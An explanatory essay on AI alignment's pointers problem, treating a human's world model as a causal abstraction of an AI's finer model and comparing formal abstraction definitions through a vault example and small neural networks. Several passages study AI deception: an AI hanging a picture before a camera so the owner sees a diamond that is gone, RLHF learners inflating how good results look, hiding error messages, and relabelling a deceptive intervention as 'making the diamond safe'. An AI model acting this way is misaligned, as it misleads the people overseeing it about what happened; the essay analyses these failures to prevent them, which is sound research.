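# Modeling a human's world model as a causal abstraction of an AI's finer model

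## Why values that depend on unobserved variables are hard to hand to an AI

Most of the things people value can't be observed directly. A parent wants a child to be happy but can judge this only from the child's face and tone of voice. People hope that a friend who moved away years ago is doing well, and may never find out. The child's happiness and the friend's welfare are variables in the person's model of the world. An AI that has learned to predict the world in some other way may have no such variables, and then an instruction to promote them would not refer to anything in its model. One proposal from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on what people want, tries to address this problem by treating the human's model as a coarse version of the AI's more detailed one.

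### World models and causal equations

A world model is an agent's internal account of what exists, how it behaves and what the agent's actions would change. The set of variables and kinds of thing it uses is its ontology. A few of these variables match sensory input. The rest are latent variables, which the agent infers and does not directly observe. Another person's happiness is a latent variable, and so is a tree, because the eyes detect only light and the agent infers the tree from it. More data does not always determine a latent variable's value, since even a very sharp video of a tree leaves the exact positions of its atoms unknown.

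A structural causal model, or SCM, represents a world model as equations. Each variable has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes, except for some inputs, whose values are set outside the model. *Causal Models* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a gas grill as its worked example. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and 0 otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. Meat on the grill cooks to the level of the flame, from raw at 0 to well done at 3. If the knob is at 3, the gas is connected, the igniter is pressed and there is meat on the grill, the equations give a high flame and well-done meat.

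An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation and leaving the others in place. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, so that the flame burns at 1 wherever the knob points. The meat now comes out rare, because its equation still holds, and the gas level stays at 3, because the intervention doesn't affect it. If you had only seen a low flame, without intervening, that would be a reason to think the knob was at 1. This difference makes these models useful for choosing actions, because an action sets a variable and the remaining equations determine the effects.

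*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines the general form of a causal model as a set of outside variables, a set of inside variables, a range of values for each variable, and a function F_X for each inside variable X. Intervening with X ← x gives a new model in which the constant x replaces F_X and every other function is unchanged. Each model also includes a list of allowed interventions, because its user may care about only some interventions. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a graph of the model.

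An agent can plan with such a graph if it has probabilities for the inputs and a utility function u, which assigns a number to each complete setting X of the variables. For each available action a, the agent sets its action variable A to a, uses the equations to compute the results, and averages u over the possibilities. It then picks the action with the highest average, the one that maximises E[u(X) | do(A = a)], where "do" marks an intervention.

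The agent can choose actions according to u without observing the variables in u, or even computing u. If u is a sum of many terms and the agent's choice of action affects only one of them, it only needs to compare that term across actions. So the agent can value the happiness of a stranger in another country without ever thinking about that stranger.

### A vault with two models

The following example shows how two models can diverge. It adapts a scenario from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center in which an AI guards a diamond and people judge its work through a camera. The example is much smaller than the report's scenario, and its variables and equations do not come from the report. Every variable is 0 or 1.

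The AI's model has three equations and three inputs: T (a thief enters), K (the door is bolted) and P (a picture of the diamond hangs in front of the lens).

- S, the diamond is in the vault, is 0 exactly when T = 1 and K = 0.
- V, the light at the lens looks like the diamond, is 1 when S or P is 1, and otherwise 0.
- C, the screen shows the diamond, equals V.

The human's model is simpler. It has the inputs T and K, two equations, and no variable for pictures or for light at the lens.

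- D, the diamond is safe, is 0 exactly when T = 1 and K = 0.
- C, the screen shows the diamond, equals D.

The human's utility is D. If a thief comes with probability one half, bolting the door has expected utility 1 and leaving it open has expected utility 0.5, so the human would bolt it. With no thief about, the diamond stays put and the screen shows it, in both models. The cases with a thief are these:

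| Bolt (K) | Picture (P) | In vault (S) | Light (V) | Screen (C) | D worked out from T and K | D inferred from the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The AI's model has two candidates for D, S and V. S obeys the human's first equation in every row, and V obeys the second, C = D, in every row. They differ in only one of the eight input settings, where the thief gets in and the picture is up, and in that setting neither does everything the human expects of D. Most readers will say at once that D is S because they know what vaults are for. An AI with only the two sets of equations would need to get that knowledge from another source.

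A variant of the example adds a scale under the diamond, with reading W. In the AI's model W = S, and in the human's W = D. The scale provides a second reason to favour S. When the diamond is gone and the picture is up, the scale reads 0 while the screen shows a diamond, a combination the human's model rules out.

### The pointers problem

The general question is called the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) asked which functions of which variables, if any, in the world or in another world model match the latent variables that an agent values, and what "match" ought to mean. People experience their latent variables as things in the world rather than as parts of a model, and the problem is to find what those variables point to. Wentworth idealised the human as the expected-utility agent described above, with consistent preferences, flawless inference and a clean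 set of equations. The problem remains even under these favourable assumptions.

The difficulty comes from two convictions that are hard to reconcile. The first is that people value things like cars and other people, rather than molecules or complete physical states of the world. They had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. The second is that people want things to actually be a certain way, not just to seem that way to them. If the facts are physical and the values are about happiness, something has to connect the two. Wentworth even called talk of values "actually being satisfied" a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

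One could reject the second conviction and argue that people want their friends to be truly happy only because a false front would eventually fail and disappoint them. On that account a perfect illusion harms nobody, D is whatever the screen will keep showing, and an AI only needs to predict human estimates. The owner of the vault would then have no complaint about a photograph, as long as nobody ever opened the door. Few owners would agree, and the rest of the problem is based on their view.

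Some latent variables in a person's world model correspond to nothing in the world. A person may care whether ghosts are happy, though there are no ghosts, or have a clear concept of a perpetual motion machine, though physics very probably forbids one. Other latent variables do correspond to something. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs all over the planet, and we can learn about other trees by examining one. An alien or an AI with a very different model could notice the same pattern, because it would help them make predictions too. Wentworth therefore wanted a method for determining whether a given latent variable corresponds to anything and, if so, to what.

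Without such a method, an AI has two bad options. It can plan with the human's model, in which utility is well defined, and inherit the human's mistakes. In the vault example, it would predict a blank screen whenever a thief meets an unbolted door, which is false when the picture is up. Or it can plan with its own model, which predicts the screen correctly but does not contain D, so utility is undefined. Improving the AI's model does not solve this, because the variables causing the problem are in the human's model and designers cannot choose them.

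### Why asking people is not enough

Asking people which outcomes they prefer, instead of identifying the variables they value, doesn't avoid the problem, because people can rank only what they see. Wentworth imagined an AI that shows people snapshots of possible worlds and has them rank the worlds. In one of them, a genocide is under way in a country that gets little attention. Nobody notices it in the snapshots, so that world ranks about as high as one without it. If a mass grave appears in a news photograph, the ranking drops, and the AI may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported. In the vault example, people would be ranking what the screen shows, which is the same whether the AI bolts the door or hangs the picture.

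*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this worry for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns what to aim for from people's comparisons of its behaviour. The paper assumes that the human sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to choose whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. If what the human sees depends in a fixed way on what happens, training with unlimited comparisons selects behaviour for how good it looks to the human. Whenever the behaviour that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best, the trained system makes the human overrate its results (deceptive inflation), gives up real value to make a good impression (overjustification), or does both.

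The vault example shows the first fault. If keeping the diamond is worth 1, the thief comes half the time, and bolting the door subtracts 0.1 for inconvenience, then bolting is worth 0.9, and the owner would rate it at 0.9. Hanging the picture is worth 0.5, because the diamond disappears half the time, but the owner would rate it at 1, because the screen always shows a diamond. Even if the owner knew the door was open, they would see the diamond on the screen and conclude that no thief had come.

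Lang and colleagues note that the gap would close for a human who reasoned perfectly and knew the AI's policy exactly. The vault's owner cannot know the policy exactly, because a belief about the AI's habit of hanging pictures needs a variable for pictures, which the owner's world model lacks.

Lang and colleagues also tried to correct for what the human fails to see by giving the learner the human's exact beliefs. In four small test cases with a simulated human, standard training missed the best policy every time. Training that accounted for the beliefs found it in three, one of them by what they call luck. This correction can fail because the human's choices don't contain enough information. In one of their examples, an AI installs software and can hide the error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI hid the messages, so the human's choices reveal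 only the average value of the two cases. A learner could therefore assign a very high value to hiding errors and still fit every choice the human will ever make.

Beliefs about whole histories of the world are too much to write down, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replaced them with beliefs about features, the high-level properties that a person cares about. A function λ gives the degree to which each feature is present in a course of events, and a function ε gives the degree to which the human believes it is present after seeing some observation. True value is a weighted sum of the degrees given by λ, and the human's verdict is the same weighted sum using ε. In an early experiment that they cite, an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand, but evaluators watching a video approved when the hand was merely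 in front of the ball. A learner that knew ε could attribute the approval to grasping, which the evaluators thought they had seen.

Lang and Forré give three reasons why people cannot simply report the true sum. People may not see everything that happened. Even when they do, they may be unable to tell whether a feature is present, as with the correctness of a long mathematical proof. They also may not know how much weight they give each feature.

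The repair is real, but it relies on λ, a function from what happens to the things in the human's ontology, and solving the pointers problem requires finding just such a function. The framework assumes that one exists. The two authors acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the human's features, so they propose a substitute model. It is good enough if some linear translation leads from its features to the human's and agrees with what the human believes about each observation. Lang and colleagues, who also try to fix human feedback, face a similar translation problem. They observe that an AI that answered questions about the hidden facts would need its ontology put into human terms.

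If people rank actions instead of outcomes, the procedure no longer uses the screen. Wentworth allows that this might work if people could foresee every effect of an action, their models were accurate, and those models could represent the AI's actions. In the vault example, the owner's equation for D gives the right answer about bolting the door, but the owner's model has no variable for tunnelling under the floor. Wentworth's example of such a gap is genetic engineering, which might not have fit into premodern people's world models at all. This problem would arise most often when an AI sought approval for plans that its owners could not have devised.

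It is not obvious that language solves this problem, though an AI that reads English well surely knows what "the diamond is safe" means. When a critic raised this point in the discussion that followed the post, Wentworth answered that knowing what someone means is different from acting on it. An AI trained to maximise presses of a button, and promised a press for a good power-plant design, may understand the request perfectly and still hand over a design whose defects will show up only after the button is pressed. The critic replied that this is a problem of motivation and no longer one of finding the right variable. That seems fair if words reliably pick out the right variable. The pointers problem would then be much smaller, and what remained would be training the AI to aim at that variable. Whether words do this is an open question, because two models can attach the same word to different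 things, as successive theories in physics have done with "gravity".

### Neighbouring problems

Wentworth took the name of the problem from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, who responded in January 2021 by separating several difficulties that readers had conflated. Demski treated Goodhart's law as background to all of them. An approximate measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it hard, so a roughly right match is not enough. Demski calls the central difficulty in Wentworth's post ontology mismatch. Depression is one of Demski's examples. People speak of it as a single hidden condition, while many psychologists think it is a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI that modelled each symptom and each link between them might be very well placed to help, yet have no variable for depression that it could reduce.

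Limited human evaluation is a separate problem. People lack the time and processing power to work out how good a large plan is by their own standards, and various proposals would extend their judgement with assistants or staged debates. Even unlimited time to study the screen would not help the vault's owner, because the screen shows a diamond whether or not the diamond is there, and the owner's world model cannot represent the explanation for a false image.

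This problem is also separate from the problem of inferring values from behaviour. In the vault example, the AI can know for certain that the owner's utility is D and still not know whether to protect S or V. Inferring values from behaviour has its own difficulties. Stuart Armstrong has shown that observed choices fit too many combinations of values and irrationality, and that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the bad ones, which can even include values with the sign reversed. Wentworth points out that even a perfectly rational agent's choices carry no information about people whom those choices cannot affect.

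Manipulation is a separate problem, because an AI might find it easier to change what people want than to provide it. Hanging a picture in front of the lens deceives the owner without changing what the owner wants. An AI strictly forbidden to influence anyone's wishes would still have to decide which of its variables those wishes concern. An AI that had correctly matched D with S could still try to persuade the owner to stop caring about diamonds.

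Researchers have responded to the mismatch between human and AI models in four ways. Some treat the human's model as a causal abstraction of the AI's, meaning a coarser model that gives matching results under intervention, and look for the map between the two. Others rely on latent variables that any adequate model of the same observations must determine, so that the human and the AI would already share them. Demski proposes that the AI, instead of relying on a fixed translation, use the models that best track what the human cares about, by the human's own standards. Sceptics argue that a flexible enough search can always find a match, so finding one proves very little.

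## The case for translating through a causal abstraction

An AI could serve the vault's owner without sharing the owner's concepts if it could translate into them. The abstraction map τ would do this by mapping each complete state of the AI's model to a state of the human's. For any state the AI predicts, τ gives a value for every variable in the human's model, including variables that nobody will ever observe. The human's variable for a stranger's happiness then refers to whatever combination of the AI's variables τ uses to compute it.

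A map between states isn't enough by itself, because people also use their variables to decide what to do. Causal abstraction therefore adds a condition on interventions. Intervening in the AI's model and then applying τ must give the same result as applying τ first and making the corresponding intervention in the human's model. Write ω for the function that picks the corresponding intervention, u for the human's utility, X for the state of the AI's model and Y for the state of the human's. If the condition holds for probabilities as well as for single outcomes, then for every intervention i that the abstraction covers,

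E[u(τ(X)) | do(i)] = E[u(Y) | do(ω(i))].

The AI can compute the left side with its own model, and the right side is the human's estimate of how good the action is. Because the two are equal, an AI that maximises u(τ(X)) ranks the covered actions exactly as the human would. Utility is now defined in every state of the AI's model, and the human's beliefs about the effects of actions stay true. The strongest argument for the proposal is therefore that the human's values keep their referents and can still guide decisions.

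The AI's extra detail is still useful. A coarse intervention, such as bolting a door, usually corresponds to many fine ones, and the AI can choose among them for reasons the human never considers. It can also read D directly from S, whereas the owner has to infer it from a screen.

The condition is demanding, though, because wherever it holds, the human's predictions about their own variables are already right and the finer model would not correct them. How much the human must get right depends on which interventions and circumstances the abstraction has to cover, and the published definitions differ on this.

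### Exact transformation

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, gave the definition that later authors have tightened or extended. They attach to each model a list of allowed interventions and a probability distribution over its inputs. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if some ω satisfies, for every allowed fine intervention i,

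τ(P_X^do(i)) = P_Y^do(ω(i)).

Here P_X^do(i) is the distribution over fine states after i, and τ turns it into a distribution over coarse states by mapping each outcome. ω must reach every allowed coarse intervention, so that every action the human can plan corresponds to some intervention in the AI's model. ω must also preserve order, meaning that if one fine intervention does everything another does and also sets more variables, its translation must include the other's. This lets a person reason in steps, first bolting the door and then also switching off the screen.

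*But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies this definition to AI. It discusses how to turn an intervention on a human-level variable into changes to a network's enormous graph of computations, such as edits to particular weights, and calls the 2017 paper's answer fairly satisfying.

Rubenstein and colleagues use a case from medicine to illustrate how a causal abstraction can fail. Doctors once treated total cholesterol, the sum of two types called LDL and HDL, as a cause of heart disease. Experiments that changed patients' diets gave conflicting results, because LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. Total cholesterol still has a referent, since it has a value in every state of the finer model, so a patient who wants it low wants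 something definite. But it has lost its practical role, because no equation from the total to heart disease is true and the patient can't use the total to choose a diet.

Sums and averages work when the parts are interchangeable. In an example that Beckers and Halpern take from the 2017 paper, fine causes X_1 to X_n produce effects Y_1 to Y_m by the equation Y_i = Σ_j a_ij X_j + V_i, where V_i is an input. The coarse model has only the average cause X̄ and the average effect Ȳ. If each cause's coefficients add up to the same number a, then Ȳ = (an/m)X̄ + V̄, so Ȳ is the same whichever causes someone raised to reach a given X̄. Cholesterol doesn't meet this condition because its two parts have coefficients of opposite sign.

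The vault passes the test if no picture ever hangs in front of the lens. With P held at 0, let τ set D equal to S and copy C, T and K unchanged. Suppose nobody breaks in, the door is bolted, and a guard removes the diamond, which forces S to 0. In the AI's model V and C become 0, which τ translates to D = 0 and C = 0. Forcing D to 0 in the human's model gives the same values. Now suppose a thief has come through an open door and someone rigs the screen to show a diamond, which forces C to 1. The AI's model gives S = 0 and C = 1, and the human's gives D = 0 and C = 1. There are four settings of T and K, and nine ways to force S and C or leave them alone. In all thirty-six cases, translating the AI model's result gives the same values as intervening in the human's model.

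This agreement is not unique to S. When P is 0, an AI could equally read D from V, pairing "force V" with "force D", and the two routes would still agree.

### Why Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition

Beckers and Halpern object that exact transformation can hold between models that have nothing to do with each other. Any two models will do, such as one about the weather and one about chess, if each has a single input setting with probability one and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing. If τ maps every state of the first model to the one outcome that the second produces, then the second is an exact transformation of the first, and the same construction works in the other direction. This is possible because the definition tests only circumstances with positive probability, and here there is just one.

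The vault shows why this matters for values. If the AI's probabilities gave pictures no chance at all, the full model with P as an input would pass the exact test, and the disagreement at T = 1, K = 0, P = 1 would never come up. Beckers and Halpern's first repair, uniform transformation, rules this out. For every distribution over the fine model's inputs, there must be a distribution over the coarse model's inputs that makes the transformation exact. They prove this equivalent to having a function τ_U from fine inputs to coarse inputs such that, for every input setting e and every allowed intervention i,

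τ(M_L(e, i)) = M_H(τ_U(e), ω(i)).

M_L(e, i) is the state that the fine, low-level model reaches from inputs e under i, and M_H is the coarse, high-level model. The two models must now agree in every case, however unlikely. The full vault fails because no setting of the human's inputs yields a missing diamond while the screen shows one. It passes only if P is explicitly fixed at 0 as part of the model.

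The free choice of ω is another weakness. In Beckers and Halpern's example, two models share the variables X_1 and X_2. In the first, X_2 copies X_1, while in the second, each variable has its own input and neither affects the other. Suppose the only interventions allowed are setting X_1 in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. If the states are left unchanged and ω pairs these interventions with each other, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though X_1 affects X_2 only in the first.

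Something similar can happen in the vault, with worse consequences for the owner. Suppose hanging the picture is the only intervention allowed, and P is 0 unless somebody hangs it. If τ computes D from S, then ω can translate hanging the picture as "force the screen to show a diamond", and the two routes agree for every setting of T and K. If τ computes D from V, then ω can translate it as "make the diamond safe", and the two routes again agree for every setting. An AI free to choose its own ω could therefore describe hanging the picture as making the diamond safe and still satisfy the definition.

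Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to derive ω from τ, giving a function ω_τ. A fine intervention that sets variables A to a corresponds to a coarse one that sets B to b only if τ maps the set of all fine states with A = a onto the set of all coarse states with B = b. Under τ, fixing P at 1 doesn't limit the values of S, V and C, so ω_τ translates hanging the picture as no intervention. But the picture changes what the screen shows, so the equation fails under either reading of D. Anyone who wants an abstraction here has to exclude hanging the picture from the list of allowed interventions, which at least makes the omission visible.

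They also require τ to be surjective, meaning that every coarse state is the image of some fine state. Without this, a coarse model can contain a binary variable that equals 1 in every state τ produces, with arbitrary equations for what would happen if it were 0. A person's beliefs about what angry ghosts would do could enter the model this way. Surjectivity excludes such variables, along with any other human variable with a value that no state of the AI's model maps to, such as whether a perpetual motion machine is running. A coarse model is a τ-abstraction if τ is surjective, a surjective τ_U satisfies the equation above with ω_τ in place of ω, and the coarse model's allowed interventions are exactly the translations of the fine model's.

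The analyst still chooses the list of interventions. Strong τ-abstraction removes that choice by requiring that every intervention on the coarse variables have a counterpart, and that the equation hold for every fine intervention that ω_τ can translate. Beckers and Halpern give examples where this requirement is too strict. In one, the fine variables are an object's speed v, height h and mass m, and the coarse ones are its kinetic energy ½mv² and its potential energy 9.81mh. Fixing the mass leaves every pair of energies possible, so ω_τ translates it as no intervention, but changing the mass alters both energies. In another, the fine variables are a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, and the coarse ones count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500, and setting one can restrict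 the values the other can take. Both cases allow an ordinary τ-abstraction with a shorter list of interventions.

People's values probably often have this structure. The comfort and safety of a house both depend on its temperature, and a person can care about each without believing that either could be changed alone.

Constructive abstraction, the strictest of these definitions, adds a location for each variable. It divides the fine variables into separate groups, one for each coarse variable, plus a possible leftover group that the coarse model ignores. Each coarse variable depends on its own group alone:

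τ(x) = (τ_1(z_1), …, τ_n(z_n)),

where z_k is the part of the state x that belongs to group k. In the vault, D has the group {S} and C has the group {C}, while V is left over. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the kind of abstraction that comes up most in practice. It does exclude cases like the house, where one fine variable contributes to two coarse ones. In a review of the definitions, Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, points out that exact transformation permits such splitting.

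Taken literally, their version also excludes the vault with P at 0. Forcing V leaves D and C free under τ, so it translates as no intervention, but it does change the screen. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a looser version, which tests only interventions that set whole groups belonging to coarse variables and lets τ be undefined for some values. The vault with P at 0 then qualifies. So does a model in which V and P are both leftover variables, because interventions on leftovers are never tested. That should worry the owner, since hanging the picture is such an intervention.

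### A network of thirteen variables

The looser version is easiest to see in a small neural network from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). The network's task comes from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the two objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs.

An obvious procedure is a circuit with seven binary variables. A1 and A2 describe the first pair, and A3 and A4 describe the second. B1 is 1 when A1 = A2, B2 is 1 when A3 = A4, and the answer C is 1 when B1 = B2. Suppose the second pair is two faces, each smiling (1) or frowning (0). Then B2 represents whether the faces have the same expression, which someone might care about for its own sake.

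The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output Y. Each unit after the inputs takes a weighted sum of the layer before it and replaces a negative total with 0, an operation called ReLU. The weights are as follows, with a row for each sending unit and a column for each receiving unit:

```
W1 =  1 -1  0  0      W2 =  1 -1  1  0      W3 =   1
     -1  1  0  0            1 -1  1  0             1
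      0  0  1 -1           -1  1  0  1            -0.99
      0  0 -1  1           -1  1  0  1            -0.99
```

Geiger and colleagues print the last two entries of W3 without minus signs. This must be a mistake, because without them two differing pairs would give an output of 1.98 and the wrong answer. The minus signs do appear in the formula for the larger network, which this one simplifies.

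With these weights, the first hidden layer holds max(0, X1 − X2), max(0, X2 − X1), max(0, X3 − X4) and max(0, X4 − X3). The first two are both 0 when the first pair matches, and exactly one of them is 1 when it differs. Their sum is d = |X1 − X2|, and the sum of the other two is d′ = |X3 − X4|. The second hidden layer holds max(0, d − d′), max(0, d′ − d), d and d′. The output is therefore

Y = max(0, |d − d′| − 0.99d − 0.99d′).

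If both pairs match, everything is 0. If exactly one pair matches, Y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If neither matches, the total is −1.98 and ReLU turns it into 0. So Y is 0 exactly when both pairs match or neither does.

| Inputs | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
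| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

To show that the circuit abstracts the network, we match each A with the corresponding X. We match B1 with the first two units of the first hidden layer and B2 with the other two, and each B is 1 when its two units are equal. We match C with the output Y, and C is 1 when Y is at most 0. We don't match the second hidden layer with any variable in the circuit.

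In the second row, the first pair matches and the faces differ, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. We intervene by forcing the first two hidden units to 1 and 0, the values they would take if the first pair were 1, 0. The inputs stay at 1, 1, 1, 0. The first hidden layer becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, the second becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, and Y falls from 0.01 to 0. The map translates this state to B1 = 0, B2 = 0 and C = 1. The corresponding intervention in the circuit forces B1 to 0. B2 stays at 0 because the faces still differ, and C becomes 1 because B1 and B2 are now equal, so the circuit ends in the same state that the map gave.

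*Causal Abstraction* shows that any such grouping breaks down into three operations. Applying all three to the network leaves only the circuit. Dropping the second hidden layer makes Y depend directly on the first. Merging each pair of units gives two variables, each holding two numbers. Merging values then treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same, because which member of a pair is larger doesn't affect the answer.

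This is close to ideal for someone who cares about the two faces. B2 has a known location, an AI could monitor or set it, and the circuit correctly predicts the effect of setting it. But because τ is left undefined for some values, the abstraction holds only for hidden values that some input could have produced. For example, no input makes the first two hidden units 1, 1. If the faces match, forcing the units to those values should leave the answer at 1, since the units are equal, but Y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the answer is 0. The abstraction also fails for very large values. If the faces differ, forcing the first two units to 1000, 0 gives Y = 8.01, although both pairs now count as different and the answer should be 1. Beckers and Halpern require a map defined for every value, and no such map would work with this grouping.

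### Recarving

The network is tidy because its designers set the weights by hand. Training usually spreads a variable over many units that also carry other variables, and then no division of the units into groups will locate it. *Causal Abstraction* has a miniature case. Two binary inputs, X1 and X2, feed two units holding the same information turned through 20 degrees:

Y1 = X1 cos 20° + X2 sin 20°, and Y2 = −X1 sin 20° + X2 cos 20°.

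An output unit undoes the rotation and computes whether both inputs are 1. When they are, the two rotated units hold 1.28 and 0.60. To make the network act as if X1 were 0 and X2 were still 1, one must change those units to 0.34 and 0.94. Changing either unit alone alters both X1 and X2.

A recarving is a reversible change of variables, here a rotation back by 20 degrees. If F is the function that collects all of a model's equations and R is the recarving, then the recarved model has the equations

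F_R(v) = R(F(R⁻¹(v))).

A recarving describes the same system in other coordinates without losing information. Setting one of the new variables corresponds to an operation on the old model, but that operation may be more complicated than fixing a variable at a constant. In the example, the operation moves Y1 and Y2 together by an amount that depends on their current values. Geiger and colleagues define abstraction-under-translation relative to a class of permitted recarvings, such as all reversible linear maps. The definition requires the coarse model to be a constructive abstraction of some permitted recarving of the fine model.

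Tilted variables also matter in a dispute over the older definitions. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) offer as counterexamples concepts that lie at an angle to the fine variables. These are certainly not constructive, but it is doubtful that they are strong in the original sense, because no ordinary intervention on the fine variables sets one tilted concept and leaves the other free. The example works if one also allows the more complicated operations that recarving introduces, and that seems the better lesson to draw from it.

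Recarving can also leave a concept without a separate location. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start with two binary variables, x1 and x2, that are the human's concepts. They replace them with y1, which is 1 when x1 and x2 differ, and y2, which equals x2. No information is lost, since x1 is 1 exactly when y1 and y2 differ. But x1 now depends on both new variables and x2 depends on one of them, so the two concepts no longer have separate groups of variables. Forcing x1 to 0 now means copying y2 into y1 rather than setting a variable to a constant. The models still agree under corresponding interventions, so the transformation is exact, but it is no longer constructive.

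Zaghw and colleagues also prove which changes are always safe for a given division of the fine variables into groups. Any reversible change inside each group, followed by any compatible reshuffling of the variables, preserves every constructive abstraction built on those groups, as long as the record of which variables belong to which concept is updated too. Every other reversible change breaks at least one such abstraction, though not necessarily the one somebody cares about. So if retraining an AI rearranged the two units that hold the faces' sameness and mixed nothing else into them, the person's variable would still be there. If retraining mixed the groups, that variable might be lost.

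It is harder to say how far to trust a recarving. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the matching task, in which G1 is 1 when the first pair matches, G2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies G2. Defining B2 as 1 exactly when G1 = G2 gives a reversible change of variables that turns this circuit into the original one. But no single part of the second circuit compares the two faces. To imitate forcing B1 to 1 in the original, one must fix G1 at 1 and also rewrite G2's equation so that it compares only the third and fourth inputs.

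Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept this as a genuine implementation, because the operations give complete control over the behaviour that the original circuit describes. They add that such a match may explain little. If the operations are foreign to how the system works, there is little reason to expect the match to hold for new inputs. This reservation is serious for values, because people want the AI to keep tracking what they care about in situations nobody has checked. It is a reason to allow only a narrow class of recarvings, such as rotations. The sceptical case starts from a theorem that, under mild conditions, a match always exists if any recarving is allowed.

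### Choosing a definition

Researchers have not agreed on one definition. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, write that the field has no unified formalism and no consensus on which of several related notions suits which situation. They propose a common framework, and in doing so they add a new and stricter notion. The definitions differ in the following ways:

| Definition | Interventions tested | Where the human's variable is | Probabilities |
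|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | A chosen list, paired by a freely chosen ω | Some function of the whole state | The two models' distributions must match |
| Uniform transformation | The same | The same | A match must exist for every distribution over the AI's inputs |
| τ-abstraction | A chosen list, paired by τ | The same | Agreement for each input setting separately |
| Strong τ-abstraction | Every human intervention, and every fine one that τ can translate | The same | The same |
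| Constructive abstraction | The same as strong, or only whole groups in the looser version | A separate group of variables | The same |
| Abstraction after a recarving | Whole groups of the new variables | A separate group of the new variables | Deterministic models only |

Requiring the probabilities to match is often a drawback when carrying over values. Suppose the owner believes that a thief comes every second night, and the AI knows that one comes only one night in a hundred. The two models, as they stand, fail the exact test, although they agree entirely about what thieves and bolts do. A τ-abstraction requires only agreement about these effects, so the AI can combine the owner's utility with its own probabilities. If the inconvenience of bolting the door lowers utility by 0.1, as before, the owner would bolt it, expecting a utility of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The AI would leave it open,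 expecting 0.99 instead of 0.9. The owner might protest, but the AI's choice is better by the owner's own values. The AI's ranking should differ from the owner's here, because the owner was wrong about how often thieves come.

Exact transformation is a better fit when the aim is to reproduce a human's actual judgements, or when both models come from data and only their distributions are known. Often only a few questions matter. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) defines a kind of consistency that covers only a chosen family of queries, with or without the constructive requirement. This is enough for an owner who will only ever decide whether to bolt the door, but the guarantee doesn't cover queries outside the family.

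Monitoring or setting a valued variable inside a network requires knowing where it is. This favours constructive abstraction, if necessary after recarving the network's variables. The looser definitions make D a function of the AI's whole state, which is enough for scoring plans but doesn't give an engineer a particular component to examine.

The direction of translation also matters. Lorenz and Tull distinguish two kinds of abstraction. One starts from a question in the coarse model and finds its counterpart in the fine model, while the other starts from a concrete intervention in the fine model and finds its counterpart in the coarse one. An AI has to translate downward to follow an instruction such as "keep the diamond safe", and upward to work out what a plan it has already devised would mean to the owner. A missing counterpart does the most harm when translating upward.

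Their stricter notion, mechanism-level abstraction, requires each equation of the coarse model to have its own counterpart among the fine model's mechanisms. This would suit an owner who wants assurance that thieves and bolts lead to the expected D, and for the reasons the owner supposes. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often real abstractions meet this requirement. Englberger and Dhami had independently reached a definition that, according to Lorenz and Tull, is equivalent after a necessary correction.

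Englberger and Dhami also distinguish two reasons for merging fine values into one coarse value. The fine values may have the same effects, or the same causes may influence them alike. The choice between these can matter for a variable people care about. Suppose two states of a child lead to the same behaviour but only one of them is painful. Merging by effects on behaviour would treat the two states as equal, even though a parent would not.

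τ-abstraction appears to be the minimum requirement for an AI that follows a person's values while using its own knowledge. It ties interventions to the map between states, covers unlikely circumstances, and does not import the human's mistaken probabilities. An AI that invents its own actions needs more, because nobody can list those actions in advance. Strong abstraction comes closest to covering them, but it does not cover interventions that τ cannot translate. It also fails when an intervention, such as hanging a picture in front of the lens, corresponds to no intervention in the human's model but changes something that model describes.

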